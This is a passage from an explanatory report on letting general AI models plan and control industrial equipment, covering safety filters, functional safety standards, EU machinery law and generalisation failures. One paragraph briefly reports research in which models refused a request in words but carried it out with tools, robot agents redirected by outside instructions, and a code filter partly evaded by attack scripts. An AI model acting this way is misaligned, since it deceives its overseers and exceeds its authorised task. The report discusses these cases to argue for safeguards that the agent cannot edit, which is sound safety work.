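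An earlier robot-arm study, *Towards Online Safety Corrections for Robotic Manipulation Policies* (2024), shows more clearly how safety controls can reduce task success. A trained controller always reached its target but had collisions, at a rate of 32% in the easiest environment. A filter that corrected its movements reduced collisions to zero in every environment. With the filter, the arm still reached its target every time when obstacles left enough room, but its success rate fell to 83% in the hardest case, where an obstacle blocked the workspace.

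Vyas and Mercangöz tested the language model GPT-3.5 on real equipment, a pair of small laboratory heaters with a fan cooling one of them. The model had to keep their average temperature steady, and separate steps checked each power setting it proposed. Its average error was about 35% larger than that of a PID controller, the standard feedback controller in industry. Each decision took 34 seconds on average and 73 seconds at worst. The heaters kept running while the model worked, so its information went out of date and it needed more retries. In the imaginary oven at full power, the temperature would rise 3.4°C in 34 seconds. GPT-3.5 is an old model and newer ones may decide better or faster, but a cheap PID controller already does this job well. The experiment is a good argument for having the model choose targets and leaving second-by-second control to conventional equipment.

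*Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* (Penkov, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes roughly this division of work on a real machine, which makes X-ray mirrors by depositing very thin layers of material in a vacuum. A language-model agent wrote the recipes, which set how long each layer was deposited. A PLC controlled the vacuum and gas, and the computer that ran the recipes could read the state of the vacuum but not control it. The agent's access key determined which tools it could use, and hardware interlocks applied to its commands as they did to those of a person at the control panel.

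The target was a stack of 30 pairs of layers, each pair 6.85 nanometres thick. In the first scored attempt, the thickness was 20% off. After people measured the mirror and the agent received the result, the error fell to 2.26%. After another round it was 0.79%, well inside the 3% limit Penkov and colleagues had set beforehand. This is unusually direct evidence that an agent can do useful production planning behind fixed controls. But it covers one product in one chamber, and people amended the agent's instructions seven times, partly to supply process knowledge missing from the records. Penkov and colleagues also planned to make a comparison mirror from a human-written recipe but did not.

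They found 16 ways in which the agent's interface could fail. In one, the software accepted a command to turn on a power supply and then discarded the command, so the supply stayed off while the agent continued as if it were on. The command to abort also returned at once, although the machine took about 30 seconds to shut down.

Fixed controls also have to withstand agents that exceed their authorised task. Taukoor and colleagues cite research in which models refused a request in their text but carried it out anyway using software tools, and other research in which outside instructions redirected robot agents. This research covered computer systems and robots rather than factories, and it doesn't show how often an industrial agent would do the same. It is still a good reason to enforce permissions in software that the agent cannot edit, as Penkov and colleagues did. Nobody has deliberately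 attacked the Penkov group's controls, but the group reports that another laboratory ran 1,932 attack scripts against its own filter for model-written code and found that one stage could be evaded.

### What the limits miss

The most serious objection to the middle position is that a factory can stay within every safety limit and still make bad products. When Penkov and colleagues' agent made its first scored mirror, it used the calibration figures it had received and its recipe was valid for the machine, but the layers still came out 20% off. The researchers acknowledge that their safety controls contain no model of the deposition process. In the oven, a setpoint of 165°C is as permissible as 180°C, but the lower temperature might leave every part with a coating that peels a year later.

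Slow changes are harder to notice. If an oven's temperature sensor drifts until it reads 5°C too high, the PLC will hold the air 5°C too cold. The model's requests, the checker and the PLC will all appear to work while quality declines a little each week.

A series of permitted steps can also cause harm that no single step would. If the checker lets the model extend a bake by up to ten minutes at a time, six extensions could add an hour and ruin the coating, even though each was within the limit. Robotics researchers have the same problem. *Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models* (2025) proposes a safety layer that restricts the actions of general-purpose robot models using a method called ATACOM. But AIhub's *Robot reinforcement learning safety in real world applications* (2021) acknowledges that ATACOM ensures safety at each step, not over the long term. In self-driving research, *Mission-Level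 Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) finds that earlier filters mostly check for immediate dangers such as collisions, and adds a check that the vehicle can still complete its journey after a command.

### Product checks, rate limits and approvals

Supporters can reply that, besides setting machine limits, a plant can inspect the product, limit the speed and total size of changes, and require a person to approve steps that are hard to undo.

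Product checks guard against a wrong specification and a slow decline in quality, provided they are independent of the model. In the mirror experiment, people entered all the measurements that determined whether a mirror passed, and the agent could not alter them. The decisive X-ray measurement took time because it happened outside the laboratory, so the researchers added a quicker thickness test on the day of production to catch the worst failures. A factory waiting for a slow test must either hold its stock or risk making more bad parts. Some defects, such as a coating that fails after a year, may not show up in any quick test.

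Limits on rates and totals can prevent harmful sequences of actions. For example, a cap on total bake time would stop the six extensions. But somebody has to think of the sequence before writing the cap, and every limit blocks some useful actions. Under the oven's rule of one 10°C change every 15 minutes, going from 160°C to 200°C takes at least 45 minutes, even when the oven could safely do it in ten minutes.

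Human approval is the most flexible of these measures, because a person can consider circumstances that no rule covers. Penkov and colleagues required it before the agent could change the source material or try a new pair of materials. It is also slow. If an agent makes 40 requests a day and each takes an engineer five minutes to review, approval takes more than three hours. A plant could reserve approval for irreversible steps, but it would have to identify them correctly, and the sixth extension of a bake may look as reversible as the first. CISA says that when AI directly influences control, problems can escalate before operators notice them, so approval cannot replace automatic protection.

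The engineers can protect the oven with the same limits whatever it bakes. But the limits that protect the product depend on the part's coating, metal and thickness, so the engineers may have to set new ones for each order. For short production runs, this brings back some of the task-by-task work that a general model was supposed to remove.

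## The case for validating every task first

Supporters of validating every task first doubt that one set of safety limits can keep the powder-coating oven safe for every job. Suppose the model receives an order for parts that workers have just washed in solvent, and decides to dry them in the oven at 170°C. The setpoint is within the permitted range, the exhaust fan is running, and the air stays far below 230°C, the temperature at which the thermostat cuts the power. But the engineers chose these limits for powder coating, and a fan sized for that job may not remove solvent vapour fast enough, so the vapour could explode.

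On this view, no system should control equipment until someone has shown that it is safe for that particular task. Until then, a general model should only advise. If it suggested drying the parts in the oven, an engineer who knew about solvents would reject the idea.

Much of functional safety practice applies a similar principle, but only to safety functions. Plants routinely change ordinary recipes and schedules without a formal safety case for each change. The strict view extends the principle to everything a general model does to equipment.

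### How functional safety works

Engineers mainly use three standards. IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), is the general standard for safety functions that depend on electrical, electronic or programmable equipment. IEC 61511 adapts it to process plants, such as refineries and chemical works, and ISO 13849 covers the safety-related parts of machine controls. All three use much the same method, though they differ in detail.

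Engineers start with a hazard analysis, listing what could go wrong, how often and with what result. Suppose they find that a fault leaves an oven's heaters on about once in ten years, and that each such fault would start a fire if nothing stopped it. The company will accept one such fire in 5,000 years.

The engineers then assign a safety function to the hazard, in this case cutting the heater power at 230°C. They can work out how reliable it has to be by dividing the acceptable rate of fires by the rate of faults:

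(1 ÷ 5,000) ÷ (1 ÷ 10) = 0.002

The function may therefore fail at most one in 500 times that the oven needs it. IEC 61508 turns figures like this into safety integrity levels, using one scale for functions that have to act no more than once a year and another for functions that act more often or all the time.

| SIL | Chance of failure when needed (once a year or less) | Dangerous failures per hour (more often) |
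|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The oven's thermostat needs SIL 2. For machines, ISO 13849 uses performance levels from a to e instead. Engineers choose the level based on how serious an injury could be, how often people are exposed to the danger and whether they could avoid it. Level d covers the same range of hourly failure rates as SIL 2.

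Engineers then verify that the design is good enough. Hardware fails at random, so they can calculate with failure rates. For a simple function with one sensor and one switch, the average chance of failure when needed is roughly the rate of hidden dangerous failures multiplied by the time between tests, divided by two. With 4 × 10⁻⁷ such failures per hour and a test every year (8,760 hours), the chance is 0.00175, which meets this oven's target of 0.002. With a test every two years, it is 0.0035, which is still within SIL 2 but misses the target.

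Software needs different treatment, because a programming mistake causes the same failure every time the conditions for it arise. IEC 61508 therefore prescribes how software is developed. Engineers write down what the software must do, trace each requirement through the design and the code, and test the software against the requirements, using stricter methods at higher safety integrity levels. Finally, they validate the installed function on the real oven.

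A later change could undo the validation work, so IEC 61511 requires engineers to analyse how a proposed modification would affect functional safety before anyone makes it. If it would have an effect, they return to the earliest affected step and repeat the work from there.

### What engineers need to know in advance

Using a general model does not change the hardware calculation, because a contactor wears out at the same rate whether a person or a model planned the batch. But the other steps depend on knowing what the equipment will do.

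The hazard analysis is the most vulnerable part because engineers can only list hazards for uses they have thought of, and nobody had thought of solvent. A model that accepts open-ended requests has no fixed list of uses to analyze.

The SIL calculation also assumes a known rate of faults. If the model pushed the oven past 230°C once a year instead of once in ten years, the thermostat must fail no more than once in 5,000 occasions and would need SIL 3. To prevent optimistic estimates, IEC 61511 bars engineers from assuming that an ordinary control system fails dangerously less than about once in 11 years (10⁻⁵ times per hour). No comparable figure exists for a general model on a new task, and estimating one could take very many hours of testing.

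Supporters of the middle position have a good reply to this second problem, which is to assume that the model makes mistakes often and fit a SIL 3 function from the start. This costs more but works for any hazard on the list. It doesn't help with the solvent, because a more reliable thermostat still measures only temperature.

Verifying software requires a written specification. A PLC program has one, but no document defines a foundation model's correct response to every possible order. Zhang lists verification as an "open research problem" for agents. Change control works when an engineer proposes a change and waits for approval, but a model that writes a new process for each order may change how the equipment is used several times a day without anyone regarding it as a modification.

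### Standards for AI in safety functions

The current edition of IEC 61508, from 2010, recommends against using AI to correct faults in safety software at SIL 2 or above. It was not written with language models in mind, and the standards bodies have since started work on documents that deal with modern AI.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on functional safety and AI, offers guidance but sets no requirements. It sorts AI technology into three classes: technology that existing safety standards can handle, technology that needs extra methods to reach the same goals, and technology for which no adequate methods are known. It separately considers how closely the AI is involved with safety, ranging from AI that makes decisions within a safety function to AI that has no influence on any safety function because engineers have separated it well enough and controlled its behaviour.

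The solvent example suggests that a planning model is hard to classify as fully separate, although supporters of the middle position would like to do so. The model did not alter the thermostat, but it changed the job so that the thermostat was no longer enough. In the report's scheme, the model seems closer to an intermediate category, in which the AI is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly.

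*IEC TC 65 Industrial-process measurement, control and automation* (Belliardi, 2026) lists the standards work that is still unfinished. Belliardi, secretary of the IEC committee on industrial automation, was giving a personal opinion at a NIST workshop in May 2026. ISO/IEC 22440, a successor to the technical report, is to have three parts, covering requirements, guidance and examples of applications. A third edition of IEC 61508 and a new series on industrial agents, IEC 63718, are also in progress. Until the requirements are ready, engineers who want to put a foundation model inside a safety function have only guidance on AI and a general standard written for conventional software.

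In the meantime, according to Belliardi, AI in manufacturing has to meet the existing functional safety standards. The slides give several reasons why this is difficult. Random variation in the outputs makes risk hard to quantify, and engineers may be unable to reproduce an incident. They may also be unable to patch only the faulty component and may have to retrain the model on new data, which under change control could mean validating the whole model again. Belliardi nevertheless thinks cyber security standards are further behind than functional safety standards.

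ISO 10218, which the International Organization for Standardization revised in 2025, gives some support to the strict view for robots. One part covers the robot itself and the other covers robot applications and the cells they run in. The revision replaces the term "collaborative robot" with "collaborative application", because whether people can safely work beside a robot depends on what it is doing. For example, an arm that is harmless carrying a sponge is dangerous carrying a knife. Someone therefore has to validate the application, which changes each time a general model moves the arm to a different task.

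### Official guidance on language models

CISA and its partner agencies warn that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions, wording that leaves some room for exceptions. Their reason is reliability, since a model can invent plausible but false information. In their guidance, "safety" on its own always means functional safety, so the warning covers a decision such as whether to override a pressure trip, but not which order to run first.

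Elsewhere in the guidance, CISA tells operators to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, and not only for safety functions. It also describes a testing sequence in which operators start on test equipment, move to more realistic systems that include real hardware, and test the AI in production only after it has done well enough in those earlier stages. Operators should also know in which states the system can fail to give accurate results, and set thresholds for returning the process to conventional control.

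The agencies place language models mostly in business networks, where the models might work on data exported from the plant. The agencies prefer designs that send data out without giving the AI a lasting connection back in. This is close to the advisory role that the strict view recommends, but the guidance doesn't call for separate validation of every task. It is also voluntary and addresses operators of critical infrastructure, so a furniture factory could reasonably consider it good advice but not meant for factories like itself.

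Limiting the model to an advisory role is not a complete safeguard. An engineer who approved the solvent job without thinking about vapour would cause the same explosion as a model that started the oven itself. CISA warns that false information from an AI can lead people to create unsafe operating conditions or damage equipment. It suggests training staff to check the AI's output against other evidence, such as a separate temperature sensor or their own senses.

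### The law in the European Union

The two most relevant European laws are the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act. The Machinery Regulation, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), sets health and safety requirements for machines and replaces a 2006 directive. The AI Act covers AI more generally, and its heaviest duties, including risk management, record-keeping and human oversight, apply to systems it classes as high-risk. In July 2026, the AI Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), amended both laws and changed how they fit together.

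Many articles and papers still give dates that no longer apply. IBF Solutions, a machinery-safety consultancy, lists a correction that moved the start of the Machinery Regulation by six days, and the Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties.

| Rule | Current date | Superseded date |
|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation applies | 20 January 2027 | 14 January 2027 |
| High-risk duties for uses that the AI Act lists itself | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2026 |
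| High-risk duties for AI in products under other safety laws | 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2027 |
| AI requirements added to the Machinery Regulation | By 2 August 2028 | – |

The December 2027 date can affect factories too. The AI Act's listed uses include assigning work to people based on their behaviour or personal traits, and monitoring their performance. A model that ran a whole factory might well do both.

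Besides changing the date for machines, the Omnibus moved machinery from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's annex of product laws. Makers of Section A products have to meet the high-risk duties directly, alongside the law for their product, while for Section B the requirements reach manufacturers through the product law. Machinery was the only category moved, though Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus Deal Reached* (2026), a legal commentary, reports that a group of countries led by Germany wanted to move all of Section A.

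EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, from a French organisation that works on occupational risks, explains that machine manufacturers will not, in principle, need a separate assessment under the AI Act. Instead, the European Commission must add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect those of the AI Act. Until standards for these new requirements exist, manufacturers can rely on the standards that support the AI Act.

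Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* criticises moving machinery out of Section A because it leaves AI safety components in machines without equivalent rules for two years. The worry is reasonable, but the move is not the main cause of the wait, because the postponed duties would have started only in August 2028 even if machinery had stayed in Section A. The move adds the risk that the Commission will deliver the new requirements late or in a weaker form.

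The Machinery Regulation requires control systems with "self-evolving behaviour" to keep a machine within its "defined task and movement space", so a model covered by the rule could not simply give a machine a new kind of job. This is about as close as the law comes to the strict view that every task should be validated first. Lawyers could dispute whether "self-evolving behaviour" covers a foundation model that no longer learns once it is installed.

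Much also depends on what counts as a safety component. The Omnibus excludes AI that serves only non-safety purposes, such as automation, performance optimisation or quality control, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A model that only schedules orders is presumably outside the definition. A model that sets the oven's temperature is a less clear case. Its supplier could argue that the separate thermostat prevents any danger. That argument would give companies a legal reason to keep independent safety functions, but it would be weaker if the same model could also put solvent-washed parts in the oven.

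### Who is responsible for a process that a model invents

A model cannot be the manufacturer of a machine under EU law, because only a person or an organisation can. The Machinery Regulation has no special rule for processes that a model generates, so the ordinary definitions apply.

Euronorm's *The new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* explains that anyone who substantially modifies a machine legally becomes its manufacturer and must repeat the CE marking process, in which manufacturers declare that a product meets EU rules. Non-professionals who modify a machine for their own use are exempt, but this would not help a factory. A modification, whether physical or digital, is substantial if the original manufacturer did not foresee it, it creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk, and it calls for significant new protection, such as guards that require changes to the safety controls.

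Baking coated parts at 190°C is ordinary use of the oven and doesn't modify it. Drying solvent-washed parts creates a hazard that the oven's manufacturer may not have foreseen, and making it safe would probably mean adding vapour detection or stronger ventilation to the safety controls. A plant that made those changes could well count as the oven's manufacturer. If it ran the job without them, a lawyer might call that misuse of an unmodified oven. The plant would still be responsible as an employer, because a separate EU directive requires employers to provide equipment that suits the work.

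A company may also count as the manufacturer of a whole production line if a model links machines, such as an oven, a conveyor and a robot, so that they work as a single unit, and the company puts the line into service for its own use. Engineers who build such a line normally know they are taking on a manufacturer's duties, but if a model rearranges production overnight, the company could acquire those duties before anyone there notices.

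The model's supplier may owe the plant less help than one would expect. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, a company that turns another's AI system into a high-risk one becomes its legal provider, and the original provider must share technical documentation, disclose known failure modes and give access for testing. But the European Parliament and Council exempted providers that have clearly ruled out such a use, which a supplier of general models could easily do in its terms.

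Even that duty, set out in Article 25 of the AI Act, may not apply to machinery. Article 25 is neither among the articles that still apply directly to AI in machines nor among those the Commission must carry over into the Machinery Regulation. Another part of the AI Act requires suppliers of general-purpose models to give some documentation to companies that build AI systems on them. A plant would probably need to negotiate a contract for anything more, such as access for testing.

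### Testing families of tasks

One objection to validating every task first is that it cancels much of the benefit of a general model. Factories with short production runs, which stand to gain the most from such a model, would also have to repeat the tests most often.

Validating every task first may not hold plants back much at present, because few of these models are ready to act. *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen, 2026) assessed 324 robot models against 149 criteria for industrial use, and even the best met only a fraction of them. A language model helped with the scoring, which the researchers compared with expert judgements, and the survey covers robots that handle objects, not production planning. Still, a plant that waits for validation is not giving up a proven alternative. Delay will become a stronger objection as models improve.

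Critics can also say that the strict view holds models to a higher standard than people. An experienced engineer may write a new oven recipe and run it the same day without formal validation. The difference is partly justified, because the plant has other reasons to trust the engineer, including training, years with that oven and personal responsibility for the result. The engineer would also probably have smelled the solvent. But engineers make mistakes too, and if a model made fewer of them on the same work, a stricter rule for the model alone would be hard to justify.

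A more practical answer is for plants to validate families of similar tasks together, as welders already do. Under ISO 15614-1, a standard for testing welding procedures, a successful test weld of several passes on steel plate 20 mm thick generally qualifies the procedure for plate between 10 mm and 40 mm. The manufacturer needs a new test for plate outside that range or after a change in another important variable.

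For the oven, a family might consist of steel parts up to 5 mm thick, coated with one of three named powders and baked at 160°C to 200°C. Engineers would test the thinnest and thickest parts, each powder and a fully loaded oven. They would also submit some orders from outside the family to see whether the system rejected them. The model could then act freely within the tested operating envelope and only advise outside it.

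Testing parts by family could save a lot of money. In the earlier example, testing each new part cost $250 a unit in a run of a hundred. Suppose instead that testing a family of 20 parts costs $60,000, plus a $1,000 check when each part first goes into production. If the plant makes a hundred of every part, testing costs $40 a unit. But if customers order only three of the 20 parts, it costs $210 a unit, only slightly less than testing each part separately. Testing by family therefore suits companies that can predict what kind of work they will get, even if they can't predict the exact orders.

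Engineers can test some members of a family of welds and infer how the rest will behave, because they understand how thickness affects a weld and the effect is gradual. That inference is less certain for a language model, which might handle parts of 2 mm and 5 mm correctly and then mishandle one of 3 mm because the customer gave the thickness in inches. The middle position's fixed format and software checker would help if they also covered units. Belliardi observes that successful AI systems in manufacturing already contain a lot of custom work of this kind, which is expensive and does not transfer to other systems.

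Something other than the model also has to check whether an order belongs to the family. Software can do this reliably if the order form records every property that matters. The solvent-washed parts might be steel, 3 mm thick and due for a bake at 170°C, and the software would reject them only if the form recorded how they were cleaned.

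## Whether general skill carries over to an untested industrial task

An engineer who validates the powder-coating oven on the thinnest and thickest parts in a family assumes that the parts in between will behave similarly. Giving one model the whole job requires the much larger assumption that a model with a good record on many kinds of work will also do well on a machine, material or sensor it hasn't been tried on. If that is usually true, much of the testing required under the strict view would find nothing wrong, but a good record is a poor reason to skip the test if the assumption is often false.

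### How one model's proficiency affects every job

When a plant uses a separate model for each job, the models have separate weaknesses. A crack detector that works poorly on shiny castings does not affect how well the scheduler handles a rush order. If one model does both jobs, and also designs parts and plans robot movements, the quality of all this work depends on that model's particular strengths and weaknesses. Zheng and colleagues blamed limited spatial reasoning for the defects in their phone stand. The same weakness would presumably make the model worse at designing a fixture, stacking parts in an oven or choosing a path for a robot arm. A model with better spatial reasoning might improve at all of these jobs at once.

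Researchers can't measure proficiency directly, so they give a model a set of tasks and report the share it gets right. A model can score high overall and still fail almost completely on one machine. Suppose two models look for faults in ten kilns. The first finds 90% of the faults in every kiln. The second finds 99% in nine of the kilns and only 9% in the tenth, perhaps because that kiln has an unusual sensor. Both models average 90%, but the owner of the tenth kiln would be far better off with the first.

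The mix of tasks matters too. If a model succeeds at a share *p* of each kind of task, and that kind makes up a share *w* of the benchmark, its average score is:

*w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + …

The model's success rate on each kind of task, *p*, is the same in a plant as on the benchmark, but each kind's share of the work, *w*, can differ. For example, a model might plan machining correctly for 98% of steel parts and 60% of aluminium ones. It would score 94.2% on a benchmark of 90% steel parts and 10% aluminium, but 67.6% in a workshop where 80% of the parts are aluminium and the rest are steel. A workshop that knows the separate success rates can calculate the expected score for its own mix of parts. But if it receives an order for a titanium part and nobody has tested the model on titanium, it must guess *p* from the results for other metals.

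### The drifting sensor in a timber kiln

According to Elektroniktidningen, a Swedish electronics magazine, the Swedish research institute RISE simulated a sawmill and had AI agents monitor its timber kiln. The agents had to diagnose faults and could request actions within preset limits. When the kiln's humidity sensor gradually began to give wrong readings, none of the tested models identified the fault. The wrong readings led to damage to the simulated timber, and no alarm went off.

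A kiln dries sawn boards by blowing warm air through the stack while vents and water sprays adjust the humidity on a set schedule. The outside of each board dries first. If the air is too dry, the outside shrinks around a core that is still wet, and the board can crack.

Elektroniktidningen does not report which way the sensor drifted, but suppose its reading drifted upward by one percentage point a day in a kiln with a target of 70% humidity. After ten days the controller would be holding the air at 60% while the display still showed 70%. As with the oven's drifting temperature sensor, the controls would appear to work normally. But the boards would lose moisture faster than expected, the vents might stay open longer than usual, and a second humidity sensor, if the kiln had one, would give a different reading. To catch the drift, an operator or agent would have to compare these signals and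 conclude that the first humidity sensor was wrong.

The trial also counts against relying on fixed limits alone, since the agents had such limits and the timber still suffered.

It is harder to judge how much the trial shows about the models. Elektroniktidningen doesn't name the models or give the number of runs, and RISE does not seem to have published a fuller account. If a model failed in all of three independent runs, its true rate of finding the fault could still be as high as 63%, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 30 failures in a row, that upper limit would fall to about 10%. Elektroniktidningen also doesn't report which other measurements the agents could see, or whether an experienced kiln operator would have noticed the drift from the same data. The trial is good evidence that current agents can miss a slow sensor fault, but it gives little indication of how often they do.

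Better evidence may come from OTTO, the project that the trial belongs to. RISE coordinates the project, which is about connecting industrial control systems safely to modern IT. Vinnova, Sweden's innovation agency, is funding it with SEK 11.8 million from April 2026 to April 2029 (*Operational Technology for Reliable Interoperability*, 2026). One planned work package covers robust and secure AI close to the process, and another covers pilots and introduction into production.

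### Results on other industrial tasks

Tests of other industrial work have produced very different results. The table sets the kiln beside some of the experiments in earlier sections.

| Task | System | Result | What counted as success | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing a drifting humidity sensor | Unnamed models | None succeeded | Identifying the fault | Simulation |
| Designing everyday objects | GPT-6 Astra | 95.9 out of 100 for avoiding collisions, 19.2 for operability | Parts that don't collide; an object that can work as intended | Simulation |
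| Planning a route from a fault back to normal operation | GPT-4o | 80–100% at the first attempt, 100% with retries | A valid route through a diagram | Generated diagrams |
| Writing a recipe for an X-ray mirror | A language-model agent | 20% error at first, 0.79% after two rounds of feedback | Thickness within 3% of the target | Real machine |
| Simple grasping | A fine-tuned robot model | About 60% | Grasping the object | Robot test |

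Averaging these figures would not make sense, because they measure different things on different models. They do suggest that agents do best when they receive a clear and accurate report of what went wrong, such as an invalid step in a route or the measured thickness of a mirror. In the kiln, the report was false. Five results are too few to establish this pattern, and people also improved the mirror agent's instructions between attempts.

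The design result shows how uneven one model's skills can be. A user who saw only GPT-6 Astra's collision score might reasonably expect its designs to work.

The equipment-diagnosis test most similar to the kiln trial is probably the one in *Can LLM Agents Efficiently Identify Appliance Faults?* (2026), which uses a simulated espresso machine. The agent makes coffee, runs diagnostic actions and reads sensors to find one or more faults. A second language model judges whether each action would help confirm the fault the agent suspects, which makes the test more informative than a simple pass or fail. An agent that suspects a blocked pipe but measures something a blockage would not affect has made a poor choice, even if it later guesses correctly. The judge can make mistakes, although it works from a description of how each action and fault affects the sensors. The paper limits its method to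 simulation and warns that using it on real appliances could damage them.

In their review of 88 papers, Henkel and colleagues also list lack of generalisation among the most commonly reported limitations, along with invented facts, unstable output, scarce data and slow responses. These reports are credible because researchers have little reason to exaggerate the weaknesses of their own systems, but a count of admitted limitations doesn't show how badly any system generalises. Ren and colleagues offer two explanations that would fit the kiln, though they don't measure either. They argue that general-purpose agents have little specialised knowledge of industrial processes and struggle to interpret how different kinds of plant data relate to one another, and that these agents adapt poorly when equipment or data drifts.

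### Process planning and robot skills

Process planning tests whether a model understands the order and limits of physical work. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied intelligent industrial robotics*, describe three ways in which models that handle both text and images fail at it. An invented example, the assembly of a small pump, shows what each might look like:

1. **Extracting the process.** The model does not reliably turn manuals and specifications into a structured list of operations and settings. It might leave out the torque for the housing bolts.
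2. **Working out dependencies.** The model produces a sequence that reads well but ignores how one step affects the next. It might close the housing before fitting the seal that goes inside.
3. **Obeying constraints.** The model overlooks geometry, forces, safety or quality. It might call for a wrench that doesn't fit between the bolt and the wall.

The second failure is especially easy to miss in a written plan, because every step is real and the language is fluent. An experienced assembler would probably catch it at once.

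The review also finds that robot models trained mainly for everyday tasks cannot carry out basic industrial operations such as driving screws or press-fitting. Press-fitting means pushing a part into a slightly smaller hole, often a bearing into its housing, and a small misalignment can ruin both. A robot that picks up the bearing every time may still be unable to press-fit it, so a high grasping score would be a poor predictor of whether the robot can assemble the pump.

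The 60% grasping figure dates from 2025 and belongs to an earlier generation of robot models. In March 2026, Kube and colleagues published a broader survey, with criteria covering eleven themes from the literature on industrial deployment. Even the highest-rated models tend to do well on only a narrow group of criteria, so a plant could not assume that a model with strong perception would also react quickly enough or operate safely. But Kube and colleagues graded the models on published evidence and did not rerun the grasping tasks, so the survey can't show whether the 60% figure has since risen.

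Kube and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of robot model that people often confuse. A "foundational" model has broad training and needs a little fine-tuning for each new job. A "generalist" model would handle a new job from instructions or a demonstration alone, much as a human operator does. Letting one model design, plan and run production would require a generalist model. They argue that success with foundational models does not automatically lead to generalist ones, which also require reliable adaptation during operation and safe behaviour under uncertainty.

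### Half the time and four times out of five

A model that can do a task may still fail at it often. METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, describes this with time horizons. A model's time horizon at a given success rate is the length of task it completes at that rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) puts the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more for 50% success, but only about 3 hours for 80% success.

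Factories usually need a success rate much higher than 80%. METR's method fits a logistic curve, in which the odds of success change by a constant factor each time the task length doubles, so the curve also gives estimates for higher success rates. The odds are 1 to 1 at 16 hours (50% success) and 4 to 1 at 3 hours (80% success). The task length halves about 2.4 times between those points, so each halving multiplies the odds by roughly 1.8.

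| Success rate | Odds | Length of task | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 16 hours or more | METR |
| 80% | 4 to 1 | About 3 hours | METR |
| 95% | 19 to 1 | About 27 minutes | Extrapolation |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | About 4 minutes | Extrapolation |

The last two rows are rough illustrations, not METR's results. METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable. The top of the curve also depends on a few failures at short tasks, some of which may be due to faulty tasks. If the true 50% horizon is longer than 16 hours and the 80% horizon is still 3 hours, the curve is flatter and the 99% horizon would be even shorter.

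More importantly, METR's tasks are mostly software work. Checking whether a humidity sensor has drifted might take a kiln operator ten minutes, which is very short on METR's scale, but it can be difficult for a model that knows nothing about that kiln. The horizons are useful evidence that reliability lags well behind ability, but a factory can't use them to estimate how often a model will fail on its machines.

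How much the gap matters depends on whether the plant can see a failure and try again. If a model succeeds 80% of the time, a perfect check catches every failure and the attempts are independent, then the chance of success within three attempts is:

1 − 0.2³ = 99.2%

This is roughly why retries worked so well in the route-planning experiment. But in the kiln the agents got no signal that they had failed, so they had no reason to try again. The attempts may not be independent either. A model that doesn't understand how a sensor fault would show up in the other readings will probably make the same mistake three times.

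### A missing tool or a missing skill

Supporters of general models can reply that many of these failures are due more to the tools than to the model. Joakim Eriksson, who built RISE's simulator, leans toward this view. He told Elektroniktidningen that an agent's tools determine how good it is, by limiting what it can see, and how dangerous it is, by limiting what it can do.

A reading of 50 degrees is normal in a timber kiln but could mean a serious fault in a cooling system, so an agent needs more than the number. RISE is working on better descriptions of industrial data, which would record what each sensor measures, where it is, what unit it uses and which values are reasonable for the process. AI Sweden's *Semantic data readiness for standardized industrial collaboration* similarly argues that data must be understandable and unambiguous as well as accessible and correct.

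Descriptions like these would probably prevent many mistakes, such as confusing inches with millimetres. They would help less with a slow drift. In the kiln example, a description would list the false reading of 70% as reasonable. Knowing where the sensor is might prompt the agent to compare it with another one nearby, but only if there is one and the agent thinks to do so.

Simulators have a similar limit. *From Detection to Action* (2026) describes a retry loop like Vyas and Mercangöz's, with a simulator that tests whether a proposed response to a fault would return the plant to a valid state. This could make an agent much better at choosing a remedy. But the simulator can't test a response until the current fault is known, and no agent in the RISE trial identified the fault.

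For some faults, a language model may be the wrong choice. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) recommends agents where engineers can't easily list every fault in advance, or where recovery involves a judgement such as reducing throughput instead of demanding more cooling. It advises against them where existing rules cover the problem, where the process needs a response within milliseconds, or where the possible faults are few enough for a fixed procedure. A drifting humidity sensor is arguably a problem that rules can cover. A second sensor, with an alarm that sounds when the two readings differ by more than three percentage points, would catch the drift unless both sensors drifted together.

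The other reply is that models improve quickly. The command-checking experiment by Taukoor and colleagues offers some support for both replies. Using a better model didn't help until the model was given the machine's state. With that information, the two larger models did well, but Llama 3.1 8B still failed every pair, which suggests that it lacked the skill to use the information. A newer model might likewise pass the RISE trial if the data already contained evidence of the drift, though a model update can also break something that used to work.

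Researchers could use the same approach to find out what went wrong in the kiln. They would give the agents and an experienced operator identical data, then add descriptions and sensors one at a time.

| Result | Likely cause | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The operator misses the drift too | The data doesn't reveal it | Add a sensor or another measurement |
| The agent finds the drift once it has descriptions of the sensors | Missing context | Keep accurate descriptions |
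| The agent has a second sensor but never reads it | Missing diagnostic skill | Use a better model, or make the comparison automatic |
| The agent reads both sensors and trusts the wrong one | Poor understanding of the process | Use a conventional alarm, or have a person diagnose the fault |

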